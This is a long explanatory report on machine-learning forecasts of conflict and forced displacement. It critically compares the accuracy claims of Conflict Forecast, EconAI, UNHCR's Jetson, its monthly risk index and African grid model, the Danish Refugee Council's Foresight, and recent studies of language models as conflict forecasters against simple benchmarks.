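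Whether a warning counts as correct depends partly on how violence is defined. The model's risk estimate for Lesotho rose in 2014, when soldiers fired shots in an apparent coup attempt, but the warning counts as false because UCDP recorded no conflict. The model missed the violence in Belarus in August 2020. In Tunisia and Cameroon, the estimated risk was high long before anyone died, which would have been too early for a one-month forecast but useful to a government planning further ahead. Mueller and colleagues say they do not forecast invasions of one country by another, which can drive out millions of people within weeks.

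News coverage limits the model in other ways. *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* (Murphy, Sharpe and Huang, 2024) cites research that found that international newspapers reported far fewer protests in Argentina, Mexico and Paraguay than national ones did, and that international sources favour cities over the countryside. The death counts are also incomplete. For Mexico in 2021, ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths and UCDP 28, because UCDP leaves out killings by unnamed armed groups. Conflict Forecast is trained on UCDP's figures, so it doesn't count most of these killings as conflict, although they may also make people flee.

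### When a warning is worth acting on

Mueller and Rauh also worked out how high the risk must be before a government should step in. Suppose a war would cost V, and an intervention costs I and prevents the war with probability p. If the risk of war is q, the intervention saves q × p × V on average, so it is worthwhile when

q > I / (p × V)

If a war costs 100 billion dollars, and an intervention costs 1 billion dollars a month and works one time in four, the formula gives a cut-off of 4 per cent, close to the 4.7 per cent that minimised total costs in the hindcasts. With that cut-off, a government would have intervened in about 25 countries a month, and violence would have followed 16 per cent of the warnings. If interventions worked only one time in 20, the cut-off would rise to about 20 per cent and the number of countries would fall to about ten.

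They estimate that the more effective interventions would have saved 13 trillion dollars. This is far too high as a forecast of real savings, because a single death can count as an onset in their data. At 100 billion dollars each, the 2,112 onsets would have cost 211 trillion dollars, roughly twice the world's annual output. They cite a World Bank estimate that the Syrian war cost 226 billion dollars in lost output up to 2016. The formula itself is sound, and an aid agency could use it with its own cost figures.

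### Warnings of mass flight

A conflict forecast alone is a poor guide to how many people will leave, so UNHCR's monthly risk index combines such forecasts with other data. EconAI instead built a model that forecasts displacement directly, using past displacement, deaths, economic data, internet searches and the news topics from Conflict Forecast. In slides for a UNHCR workshop in March 2025, the team presented two versions, one that warns of crises and one that forecasts the flow between each pair of countries. The results for both come from tests on past data, because the team had not yet begun to publish regular forecasts.

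The first version estimates the chance that a country will, in the coming year, cross EconAI's crisis line of 500 people fleeing per million inhabitants. The team scores it only on onsets. Of the 52 onsets from 2019 to 2023, 38 were hard, meaning they came after three years below the line. The table shows the results for a strict warning cut-off of 60 per cent probability and a loose one of 2 per cent.

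| Year | Onsets | Caught (strict) | False warnings (strict) | Caught (loose) | False warnings (loose) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 44 |
| 2020 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 42 |
| 2021 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 43 |
| 2022 | 22 | 4 | 0 | 18 | 23 |
| 2023 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 52 | 7 | 1 | 39 | 167 |

The strict cut-off has a precision of 88 per cent and a recall of 13 per cent. An agency using it could have acted on almost every warning, but would have received only eight in five years and had no warning of 45 crises. The loose cut-off has a precision of 19 per cent and a recall of 75 per cent. It catches 32 more crises than the strict one but also gives 166 more false warnings, about five for each extra crisis.

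With the loose cut-off, precision rose from 7 per cent in 2019–2021 to 43 per cent in 2022–2023, mainly because crises became more common. Onsets occurred in about 14 per cent of the countries below the line, up from fewer than 3 per cent. The model's ability to tell countries apart changed little. In both periods, a country with a warning was about three times as likely to have an onset as the average country below the line. An agency would have been much more impressed by the model's last two years than by its first three, when it would have seemed nearly useless.

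Most of the false warnings were for countries that already had some flight or violence the year before. Some may be near misses, since a country where 480 people per million fled counts as quiet. In a few crises from 2022 that followed a year with little flight or violence, the text data raised the estimated risk, as Mueller and Rauh's work on conflict would suggest. But the slides do not break down the 39 successes by type, so it is unclear how many depended on the text data.

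### Forecasts of who will go where

The second version forecasts how many people will move from one country to another in a year. The team compared the model's average error with that of a naive forecast, which repeats the last observed year. A relative error of 0.5 means the model's error was half the naive forecast's, and anything above 1 means the naive forecast was better. The table also gives the share of flows that fell within the model's 99 per cent prediction intervals.

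| People who moved that year | Relative error | Flows within the interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 99% |
| 1 to 100 | 0.57 | 57% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 0.64 | 66% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 0.63 | 57% |
| More than 10,000 | 0.94 | 44% |

The model beats the naive forecast in every group, cutting the error by 89 per cent when nobody moves but by only 6 per cent for the largest flows, of more than 10,000 people. The gain on empty routes is of limited use, because the naive forecast is wrong there only if somebody moved the year before, and planners need little help with routes that nobody takes.

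The results also depend on the grouping, because the team sorted the flows by their actual size, which nobody could have known in advance. A cautious model that forecasts small numbers nearly everywhere will do well on the routes that turned out empty and badly on those that turned out busy. The table therefore gives a fair picture of where the errors lie, but a user who receives a forecast of 12,000 people cannot tell from it how reliable that forecast is.

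The intervals come from a method called conformal prediction. In its simplest form, a forecaster collects the errors of past forecasts, finds the margin that covered 99 per cent of them and puts that margin around each new forecast. The 99 per cent coverage applies to all routes taken together, not to the busy ones alone. Wider intervals would miss fewer of the large flows, but the team points out that an interval can be too wide to be useful for policy.

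In one of the team's examples, the flow from Lebanon to Germany, the number for 2022 fell outside the 90 per cent interval. The intervals widened only afterwards.

The team says "this is not a spike model", meaning that it does not capture sudden, acute jumps. Large jumps are so rare that the model has few to learn from. Its intervals work well when a flow moves by one group in the table, for example from 800 people to 3,000, but poorly when a route goes from no refugees one year to more than 10,000 the next. An agency could use the model to plan for routes that people already take, but would need another source of warning for an exodus like the one from Syria in 2012.

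Yearly data make this difficult to fix. In the working paper that followed the slides, Talvi Robledo and colleagues reduce the news to topics, partly to stop the model from memorising the few crises in its training data. They combine several sets of gradient-boosted trees in a stacked ensemble, where another model learns how much weight to give each set.

### Language models as conflict forecasters

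Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can work with news reports directly, so a forecaster does not need to reduce the reports to topics. But they are hard to test on past events, because their training text may describe what happened. A model that appears to forecast the war in Tigray may only be reproducing what was in that text. A clean test needs events that happened after the training data ends.

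In an early experiment, *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 and Llama-2 forecast monthly deaths in five countries from 2020 to 2024, a period that may overlap with the models' training data. It reported that recent news and death counts helped GPT-4. The average error for Iran fell from 176 deaths to 97, but it rose slightly for Sudan and Somalia. The results for Israel and Ethiopia look like copying errors, because GPT-4 with news has the same scores for Israel as Llama-2 without it, and GPT-4's scores for Ethiopia are identical with and without news.

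Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, ran a larger and cleaner test on 22 countries. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B had to predict whether deaths in the next 30 days would exceed the recent level by more than 30 per cent, which happened in 132 of the 660 test cases. The cases run from about September 2023 to February 2026, and the training data of both models end in late 2023, before most of the outcomes.

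Nemkova scored the forecasts by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only if both are. A rule that always predicts escalation has a precision of 20 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, so its F1 is 0.333. GPT-4o also scored 0.333, and Llama scored 0.374. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, scored 0.402 using eleven figures on the previous month's violence, without the country's identity as an input. Of its 256 warnings, 78 were right.

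The language models' predictions seem to have depended on the country, not the month. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language news per violent event, including Myanmar and Yemen. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from the four countries with the most such news, so it missed the war that began in Israel in October 2023. Giving the models three months of ACLED event counts worsened their overall scores, to 0.168 for GPT-4o and 0.252 for Llama.

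This is good evidence that a language model's general knowledge is a poor basis for forecasting the timing of violence. It is weaker evidence about how well language models can forecast, because in the main test they received only a country's name and a date, while the regression had fresh data on deaths. Both language models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, gave newer models much more text to work from. They chose 11 moments in the first days of the 2026 war between Iran and the US and Israel, which began after the models' training ended. For each moment, they gave the models up to about 120,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier news and asked for probabilities on questions such as whether Iran would retaliate. There were 42 questions with checkable answers.

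On 27 February, the day before the first strikes, the models generally assessed the crisis as moving towards open war. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's analysis, the US had sent so many forces that it could hardly back down. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave more weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks and rated it more likely that the US would put sanctions first. Li and colleagues found the models more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on political ones with many actors. The models at first predicted that the fighting would be contained quickly, then shifted towards predicting a longer war as the news came in.

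The study mostly analyzes the models' reasoning, so it does not establish how accurate they were. It also covers only one crisis, which did become a war. A model that predicted war after every military build-up would have seemed accurate on 27 February, and measuring its false alarms would require testing it on crises that did not lead to war. There is also a sign that later news leaked into the test. Claude's answer for 28 February discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's own timeline dates to 3 March. One possible reason is that news sites update articles after publishing them, so an article with an early date can contain later news.

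*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, an August 2026 survey, reports mixed evidence on how well language models forecast. It notes that experts outperformed the models on ForecastBench, a test of questions on many subjects whose answers are not yet known. That test dates from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. The survey recommends live tests against strong methods that use no language model. For conflict, the obvious candidates are Conflict Forecast and the 12-month rule that led the VIEWS rankings. Neither Nemkova nor Li and colleagues made that comparison.

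## UNHCR's models: Somalia, the monthly risk index and the African grid

The EconAI model uses yearly data, which is of little help to a UNHCR field office that has to order tents for next month. UNHCR has built monthly models, first for the regions of Somalia, then for every country in the world, and most recently for small cells of land across 25 African countries. It has reported high accuracy for all three, but the figures depend heavily on what each team counted and what it compared the model with.

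### Project Jetson in Somalia

UNHCR's Innovation Service launched Project Jetson in May 2017 to forecast how many displaced people would arrive in each of Somalia's 18 regions in the coming month, including those who moved within a region. According to Petrova's 2025 thesis, *How well can machine learning tools for humanitarian forecasting be used...*, the project grew out of the agency's Winter Cell, which had studied refugee movements from Turkey to Europe in the winter of 2015–16.

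The team began with one region, Bay. It used Eureqa, a program that searches for formulas that fit a data set, compared each formula's predictions with recorded arrivals and kept the best match. Sofia Kyriazi, an engineer on the project, said in a UNHCR interview that the results were often "completely off" even when the team trained on all its data. UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation unit, later helped extend the forecasts from one month ahead to three, which UNHCR considered enough time to prepare a response.

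The inputs included past arrivals, ACLED data on conflict events and deaths, rainfall, river levels, vegetation, illness, wages and local market prices, including the price of goats. Goats need food and water and cannot travel for long, as Petrova explains, so families who expect to leave have reason to sell them first. Goat prices could then fall in market data before the families reach a camp. But drought can also lower prices where nobody leaves, so goat prices are useful only alongside other signals.

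The arrival figures came from monitors who interviewed people at checkpoints and camps. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2022), in *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people*, explain that a month with no records could mean nobody arrived or no monitor was there. They treated all such months as missing, which left the Sanaag region without data for 53 per cent of the period. Monitors cannot work safely amid heavy fighting, so the model may have had the least data on the most important months.

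#### How accurate Jetson was

According to the 2019 version of UNHCR's *Project Jetson* website, the third version of the system predicted regional arrivals with "75% to 99% accuracy". The website does not define accuracy. The team chose its models partly by R², a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely a model fits past data, so the percentages may be R² values. On the page where it published the code, UNHCR declined to endorse the reliability of any analysis based on the predictions.

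Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz, who worked on the models at UN Global Pulse, published a much more informative test. They trained a range of models on data from 2011 to 2018 and tested them on data from January 2019 to August 2020. They also tried 70 versions of simple rules, such as repeating last month's arrivals or averaging past months. The table gives the typical error in people per region per month, calculated as the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count most.

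| Method | Error one month ahead | Error three months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (a simple neural network) | 6,288 | 6,669 |
| Ridge regression | 6,389 | 7,015 |
| Average of all past months | 6,437 | 6,512 |
| Random forest | 6,471 | 6,754 |
| Average of the last 12 months | 6,632 | 6,774 |
| Same month a year earlier | 8,487 | 8,537 |
| Last month repeated | 8,594 | not tested |

The best model was 2 per cent more accurate than the average of past arrivals when forecasting one month ahead, but less accurate at three months. The models and the averages had errors of about twice the mean of 3,255 arrivals, and the two rules that repeat a single month's figure had errors of about 2.6 times the mean. The team had fitted its 2019 models differently, to each region separately, but these results still make the website's claim very hard to believe.

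The test also shows why a close fit to past data is a poor way to choose a model. A more complex neural network had by far the lowest error on the data used to train it, 1,377, but its error on the new data was 6,555 because it had largely memorised the training data.

If the researchers had compared their models only with the most common naive forecast, which repeats last month's figure, the perceptron would have looked 27 per cent better. Arrivals in Somalia vary so much from month to month that an average, which smooths out the jumps, is a better guide than the latest figure.

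An average of past arrivals can never predict anything unusual, so Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz still favoured machine learning. But their own models generally did not capture the full size of the spikes in arrivals either, even in the training data. They also pointed out that the real alternative to a model is the judgement of staff on the ground, which agencies seldom write down. Nobody can therefore say whether Jetson would have improved on what UNHCR's staff in Somalia expected.

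#### What became of it

Jetson is "no longer in operational use", according to Smith's article for the Innovation Service, *Quantifying the effects of climate and conflict on forced displacement*. The service then worked with the University of Essex on software that uses satellite images to measure drought in Somalia's regions. The work addresses how drought, conflict and displacement are connected, a question Jetson had left open.

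UNHCR has since returned to forecasting in Somalia and is building a narrower model with the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology. It predicts displacement caused by floods, which drove nearly 2.9 million people from their homes in 2023. UNHCR's *Climate and Displacement Workshop* (2025) describes the results as promising but gives no scores. Floods are probably easier to predict than war, since forecasters can predict river levels days or weeks ahead. The team plans to adapt the method to drought, cyclones and conflict.

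### The monthly risk index

An index by Geraldine Henningsen of UNHCR's Global Data Service estimates the chance that the outflow from a country will be large or will suddenly grow. She did not try to forecast numbers of people, partly because the figures are unreliable during a crisis. An earlier version, by UNHCR (2023), estimated risk 12 months ahead and included internally displaced people. The 2025 version covers only refugees and asylum seekers, but it is monthly and estimates risk one, three and six months ahead.

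#### How the index works

Henningsen puts each country in each month into one of three classes:

- A sudden increase is a month in which the outflow jumps and is above a set threshold. An algorithm finds the jumps by looking for months when the average and variability of a country's outflow change.
- A steady high flow is above the threshold without such a jump.
- The third class, neither, covers everything below the threshold.

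She repeats this for thresholds of 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 people a year, converted to monthly figures that range from about 167 to about 2,083. At the highest threshold, several agencies would need to respond together.

The model starts with 95 variables, including food prices, the toll of natural disasters, measures of governance and Conflict Forecast's estimate of the risk of violence, which is based mainly on news text. Many of them overlap, since poor countries also tend to have weak public services and few reserves for a crisis. Henningsen therefore uses principal component analysis, which replaces the variables with a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation as possible. Five of these sums capture about 90 per cent of the variation, and models that used them did better than models that used all 95 variables. Because the method keeps whatever varies most, whether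 or not it is related to flight, it could discard a rare but important signal.

To forecast March 2024 in December 2023, the model mostly uses data available in December. For conflict, it uses Conflict Forecast's December prediction for March, because people often flee as soon as violence starts. Models with these predictions did better than models with only past conflict data. But errors in the conflict forecast carry over into the index, and Conflict Forecast does not try to predict invasions.

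Finally, three gradient-boosting models each compare two of the classes, and a formula combines their results into one probability per class.

#### The scores

Henningsen's main measure is log loss. The penalty for each prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the class that occurred. The score is the average penalty, and a perfect score is zero.

| Threshold (people a year) | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
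|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 5,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 25,000 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

A score of 0.26 means that the model typically gave a probability of about 77 per cent to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score, which averages the squared errors of the probabilities, also improved, from 0.12–0.16 at the lowest threshold to 0.08–0.09 at the highest.

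These scores look good next to the article's benchmark, which always predicts the most common class. About 3 per cent of the observations were sudden increases, 33 per cent were steady high flows and 64 per cent were neither, so the benchmark would be right 64 per cent of the time. Forecasting these three percentages for every country every month would give a log loss of 0.76.

But this benchmark is easy to beat. Flows persist from month to month, so a rule that expects each country to stay on the same side of the threshold would probably get most of the 97 per cent right but miss the sudden increases. Henningsen did not test such a rule, so it is unclear how much the 95 variables improve on predictions made from last month's figures alone.

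She concludes that larger crises leave clearer signals, because the scores improve as the threshold rises. Part of this improvement is automatic, since fewer countries exceed a higher threshold and "neither" becomes a safer guess. If, hypothetically, the split at 25,000 were 1:10:89, the log loss of the forecaster who only repeats the percentages would fall from 0.76 to 0.38.

The scores also hardly worsen as the forecast horizon lengthens, and at the highest threshold they are best at six months. Henningsen takes this to mean that the warning signs last. But a model that detected approaching crises should usually do better one month ahead than six. Scores would also be stable if the model mostly identified countries that people were already fleeing.

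#### Sudden increases

The main test of the index is how well it predicts the 3 per cent of cases in which the outflow jumps. Henningsen reports AUROCs above 0.79. At 0.79, a model that raised false alarms for a tenth of the countries without a jump might catch about 45 per cent of the jumps. With 219 countries and about seven jumps a month, that would mean about three correct warnings and 21 false ones each month.

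UNHCR has said that the index predicts sudden increases with "over 80%" accuracy. Henningsen's article does not give this figure. A model that never predicted a sudden increase would be 97 per cent accurate.

The model is also overconfident about sudden increases, mainly when it gives them a 30 to 50 per cent chance. For forecasts one month ahead at the lowest threshold, predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by 10 percentage points on average. Henningsen considers the calibration good overall, but that gap is wide for an event that occurs 3 per cent of the time, since always forecasting 3 per cent would leave almost no gap.

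One step in the method probably contributes to this. To make the three models comparable, Henningsen shifts their probabilities so that the cut-off that best separates two classes becomes 50 per cent. If the best cut-off were 10 per cent, a calibrated probability of 5 per cent would become 36 per cent. The shift may help the model choose the right class, but it makes the probabilities misleading.

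#### Why the test is weak evidence

The test covers four windows, from March to June 2024. These neighbouring months have largely the same wars and governments, so the stable results are weak support for Henningsen's claim of consistent performance "regardless of temporal context". The four months would contain about 26 sudden increases at the lowest threshold and far fewer at the highest. The US task force model looked accurate for ten years before it failed, so four months of results are a poor guide to how the index will do in a different year.

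She also used the test data to calibrate the probabilities to match how common each class was in those months, which a live forecaster would not know.

The outcomes are also partly estimates. Official refugee figures arrive four to six months late, so the index uses monthly "nowcasts", which estimate the recent past. UNHCR's *Nowcasting of refugee and asylum-seeker statistics* explains that the agency has its own registration data for only about a third of refugees and asylum seekers. For the rest, it uses government figures and fills the gaps with statistical estimates. Where neither source exists, a model estimates the flows from conflict, economic and political conditions, and distance.

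Several of these are also inputs to Henningsen's index. In countries without good records, she may therefore be testing how well one model reproduces another, which is easier than predicting how many people fled. UNHCR says the nowcasts are close to 99 per cent accurate for the worldwide total, but that total counts everyone displaced at a given time. An error of 1 per cent in 40 million refugees is 400,000 people, many times the monthly flows the index is meant to detect.

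Henningsen says the index should support decisions and should not trigger aid automatically, which is sound advice because the evidence on sudden increases is so weak.

### The African grid

An agency cannot tell from a national index which border to send its staff to. Since then, UNHCR has worked with the University of California, Irvine, on CLIFDEW-GRID, which forecasts how many people will flee abroad from each half-degree cell in 25 countries of East, Central and West Africa. It uses about 180 variables on climate, conflict, food, population and government, including the Fragile States Index, which rated Syria as improving before its war.

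The forecasts leave out people displaced within their own country because UNHCR lacked detailed enough data on them. According to UNHCR's *Predicting forced displacement in the context of climate change*, 89.1 million people were displaced inside the 25 countries between 2009 and 2024, while UNHCR registered 10.4 million refugees and asylum seekers from those countries.

#### Placing refugees on the map

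When refugees register, UNHCR asks where they came from, but only a third of the records include a town or village. To place the others, the team used satellite data on buildings. If 70 per cent of a district's buildings are in one cell and 30 per cent in another, the team would first assign 700 of every 1,000 refugees from that district to the first cell and 300 to the second. An algorithm then adjusts the split by comparing these refugees with similar ones whose home is known.

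*Gridding Forced Displacement using Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.929 for this method, but that figure includes refugees from districts that lie entirely within one cell, whom the method can hardly misplace. For the refugees whom the algorithm had to place, accuracy was 0.845. Part of the outcome is therefore an estimate, as in Henningsen's index, but here it is people's places of origin that are estimated, while the total comes from registrations.

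#### Why accuracy came close to 100 per cent

At a workshop in March 2025, UNHCR (2025) presented early results for forecasts six months ahead. The team sorted each cell's monthly outflow into six groups, from zero to more than 500 people. A gradient-boosting tree model predicted the right group 80 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for a rule that repeated the last observation, so the model made about a fifth fewer errors.

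The team limited this work to the 1,785 cells, out of 6,221, from which anyone had ever fled. The other cells include much of the Sahara and the Congo Basin rainforest, where few people live. Forecasting zero for those cells is always right and takes no skill. According to the workshop slides, the team's neural networks were nearly 100 per cent accurate with those cells included and about 87 per cent accurate without them.

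Empty cells do not explain the whole difference. If the networks were right about 87 per cent of the time in the 1,785 cells and always right in the other 4,436, their overall accuracy would be 96 per cent. Something else must have differed between the two tests, both of which the team labelled preliminary. The slides also give no forecast horizon for the 87 per cent figure, so it does not show that the networks beat the tree model.

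Leaving out the empty cells gives a fairer score but introduces a small flaw, because the team chose the cells using data from the whole period. A hindcast for 2015 therefore includes a cell from which people first fled in 2023, although nobody could have known in 2015 to include it.

#### The final results

In January 2026 UNHCR published results for all the cells, using three groups instead of six: up to 10 people a month, 11 to 500, and more than 500. It tested the models on data from 2024 to 2025 and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, as Baillie and colleagues did for their instability model. The ensemble in the table combines the tree model with three neural networks.

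| People fleeing a cell in a month | Method | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 500 | Last observation repeated | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 11 to 500 | Tree model | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| More than 500 | Last observation repeated | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| More than 500 | Tree model | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| More than 500 | Ensemble | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Every method scores above 0.99 for the smallest group, because no one flees in 90.5 per cent of cell-months. The results for the largest group are more impressive, because it makes up less than 0.3 per cent of the data and random guessing would score about 0.003. At six months, the ensemble scored more than twice as high as the simple rule for this group.

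The models' advantage over the simple rule shrinks when they have to assign each cell to one group. UNHCR's overall F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.65 for the simple rule six months ahead, 0.67 for the ensemble and 0.60 for the tree model. The brief does not explain how it averages the three groups. Planners therefore gain a lot from the models if they use the probabilities to rank cells, but may gain little if they look only at a map of the most likely outcome.

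The simple rule may also be too weak a benchmark. In Somalia, repeating the previous month's figure was the worst method that Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz tested, and averages of past months did much better. UNHCR found that most spikes in its African data last only one to three months, so the last observation is probably a poor predictor here too. An average of each cell's past outflow would have been a harder benchmark to beat.

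For forecasts up to six months ahead, the final report, from February 2026, gives accuracies of about 99 per cent for small movements, 85 per cent for medium ones and 53 per cent for large ones. The model thus missed nearly half of the large movements. It gave fewer false warnings than the number of large movements it missed, so more than half of its warnings of large movements must have been right, which is a good result for events this rare.

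It is less clear how many of the large events were new. The model did best in Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan, where displacement is concentrated and has a long record. It did worse around Lake Chad and in parts of West Africa, where large outflows came from isolated cells. UNHCR's example, a forecast for February 2025 based on data up to August 2024, correctly highlighted Darfur, Burkina Faso, eastern Congo and the Lake Chad basin, but displacement had been heavy in all four for years. UNHCR has not published a test using only cells that had been quiet beforehand, which is the test that matters for early warning.

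The project set out to study slow climate change, but climate data helped only modestly, raising the score for large events by up to 5 per cent. UNHCR calls the climate data critical, and the tree model did rely on them at longer horizons. UNHCR also says in its brief that the models show correlations and do not establish causes.

#### Using the forecasts

UNHCR shows the forecasts to its staff on an internal dashboard and retrains the models every three months. It suggests using the one-month forecasts to place emergency supplies, the three-month forecasts to hire staff and negotiate access, and the six-month forecasts to repair wells or mediate local disputes before people leave. In November 2025 it presented the dashboard in Nairobi to officials from Kenya, Ethiopia, Somalia and Chad.

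The actual notice is shorter than these horizons because the forecasts start from the last month of data. The January 2026 brief used data up to September 2025, so a six-month forecast would reach only to March and give agencies two months to act. UNHCR plans monthly updates, which would shorten the delay but not remove it, since refugees enter the data only after they have crossed a border and registered.

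## The Danish Refugee Council's yearly and district forecasts

UNHCR's African grid leaves out people who flee within their own country, although they are the majority of the world's displaced. The Danish Refugee Council, Denmark's largest international aid organisation, includes them in both of its models. Foresight forecasts how many people from a whole country will be displaced one to three years ahead, which suits yearly budgets. AHEAD (Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement) forecasts how many will be displaced inside a district three to four months ahead, so that staff can act before people arrive. The council publishes its global Foresight forecasts every year, and anyone can now compare several of them with the official counts.

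### How Foresight works

The Danish Refugee Council built the Foresight model with IBM and began using it in 2020, at first for Afghanistan and Myanmar. Its *Global Displacement Forecast 2023* (2023) covers 26 countries, which account for about 92 per cent of displacement worldwide. For each country, the model forecasts the total number of its refugees, asylum seekers and internally displaced people at the end of a year. The total falls when people go home. It excludes people who fled floods or drought, and the model does not forecast where people will go.

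The system uses 148 indicators from 18 public sources, covering the economy, security, government, the environment and society. Some are published years late, so the system fills the gap by projecting each indicator from its own past values. The forecast therefore depends partly on projected data.

Much as VIEWS has one model for each month ahead, Foresight has one for each year ahead, as Nair, Madsen and Kjærum (2023), in *An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment*, explain:

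D(t + h) = f_h(x(t))

The term x(t) stands for the country's indicators in year t, D(t + h) for the number of people displaced h years later, and f_h for a set of gradient-boosted trees trained only for forecasts h years ahead. The alternative, feeding one year's forecast into the next, would carry any error in the first forecast into the second.

Users can also estimate how displacement would change if, say, conflict rose by 5 per cent. The trees' estimates of such changes were unreliable, so the system keeps their original forecast and adjusts it with a simple regression. If a 1 per cent rise in conflict was associated with 0.4 per cent more displacement, then 5 per cent more conflict would add 2 per cent, or 40,000 people to a forecast of 2 million. The council used this tool to estimate how the pandemic would affect displacement. But if the trees' forecasts are unreliable when their inputs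 change slightly, it is doubtful that they have learned how conflict or poverty makes people flee.

The system also gives a range for each forecast, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which should contain the true number half the time. Nair and colleagues had too little data to check whether it does. The annex to the 2023 edition gives only single numbers for its 2023 and 2024 forecasts.

### Foresight's record on past years

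Kjærum and Madsen (2025), in *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning*, compared 214 past forecasts with the official counts. The average error was 19 per cent of the official count and the median was 11 per cent, so the worse half of the forecasts had an average error of at least 27 per cent. Most of the 214 must be hindcasts, because they mainly cover 2015 to 2022 and the council had no working system before 2020.

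About 60 per cent of the forecasts were too low. One reason is that displacement grew in most of those years, often faster than past trends suggested. Another may be that percentage error penalises high forecasts more than low ones. A forecast of double the true figure has an error of 100 per cent, while a forecast of half the true figure has an error of 50 per cent. Modellers who choose the version with the smallest percentage error will therefore tend to get low forecasts. The forecast for Ukraine in 2022 was 0.94 million people against an actual 13.8 million, an error of only 93 per cent.

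#### Against the UN's response plans

Each year, aid agencies in a crisis country draw up a joint humanitarian response plan with the UN, and many of these plans include a forecast of the number of displaced people. Kjærum and Madsen checked 140 plans and found that the forecasts were off by 22 per cent on average and too low in about 70 per cent of cases. The forecasts in the Syrian refugee plans were too low only half the time, so planners elsewhere seem to have been less inclined to guess high.

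For 123 of the plans, the council also had a Foresight forecast.

| | Foresight | UN response plans |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 19% | 23% |
| Median error | 12% | 17% |

The difference between the averages is 160,000 people in a country with 4 million displaced people. In an earlier comparison by Nair and colleagues, the model also came closer than the plans in 9 of 13 countries. Plans for seven other countries had no usable number, so even a rough forecast would have added information there.

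However, the comparison may make Foresight look better than it is. In its tests, the model trains on data up to one year and forecasts the next, which suggests that it had the official count for the year just ended. Planners have to write their plans before that count comes out. Planners also have no agreed method, so their plans are a realistic benchmark but an easy one to beat.

#### Against a forecast of no change

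A harder test compares Foresight with a forecast that displacement will stay the same. The council has published this comparison for only two countries, in the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Card* (2020), a technical summary for a UN review. The table gives average errors for forecasts of 2010 to 2015.

| Country and method | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
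| Afghanistan, Foresight | 6.9% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| Afghanistan, no change | 7.0% | 4.9% | 8.0% |
| Myanmar, Foresight | 8.1% | 15.8% | 20.0% |
| Myanmar, no change | 15.1% | 19.0% | 22.2% |

For Afghanistan, Foresight was no better than assuming no change. For Myanmar, it nearly halved the error one year ahead, but most of this advantage disappeared by the third year. A few years in two countries are too small a sample to show how well the model works in general.

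The UN's reviewers made the same point in the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Evaluation Matrix* (2020). They asked the council to compare Foresight with a simple linear model and to test it on more countries, including some where people had fled suddenly. The council extended the model to 26 countries, but its published record for them includes no comparison with a linear model or a forecast of no change. Nair and colleagues say they found a no-change forecast "very competitive" with the model in long crises such as Afghanistan's, but they give no figures. Without them, readers can't tell whether the model's average error of 19 per cent is better than they would get by copying last year's number.

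### The published forecasts and the official totals

The forecasts the council has published since 2023 are a better test because they are live. The table compares the change forecast in each edition with the change in UNHCR's world total, in millions. That total rose by 8 per cent to 117.3 million in 2023, according to the Joint Data Center's *Global Trends*. It was 123.2 million at the end of 2024, 117.8 million at the end of 2025 and 118.2 million in June 2026.

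| Edition | Year forecast | Forecast change | Official change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2023 | +1.9 | about +8.7 | 6.8 too low |
| March 2023 | 2024 | +3.5 | +5.9 | 2.4 too low |
| March 2024 | 2024 | +3.7 | +5.9 | 2.2 too low |
| March 2024 | 2025 | +3.1 | −5.4 | 8.5 too high |
| March 2025 | 2025 | +4.2 | −5.4 | 9.6 too high |
| March 2025 | 2026 | +2.5 | +0.4 by June | open |
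| April 2026 | 2026 and 2027 | +4.2 | +0.4 by June 2026 | open |

Foresight's year-ahead forecasts for 2023, 2024 and 2025 missed the official change by 6.2 million on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 6.7 million. Foresight was more accurate in the two years when displacement rose and much less accurate in the year when it fell. Three years are too few to tell which method is more accurate, but these results don't suggest that Foresight has a large advantage.

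The comparison is rough because the model does not cover the whole world. The 2023 edition left out the Palestinian territories, so the official total includes people displaced in Gaza from October 2023, but the forecast does not. The council's own totals cover only the countries in its model. It estimated that 95 million people were displaced from those countries at the end of 2022 and 101 million a year later, a figure reported in CSR.dk's *Displacement is going to increase by more than 6.8 million people*. That rise of about 6 million is still three times the forecast.

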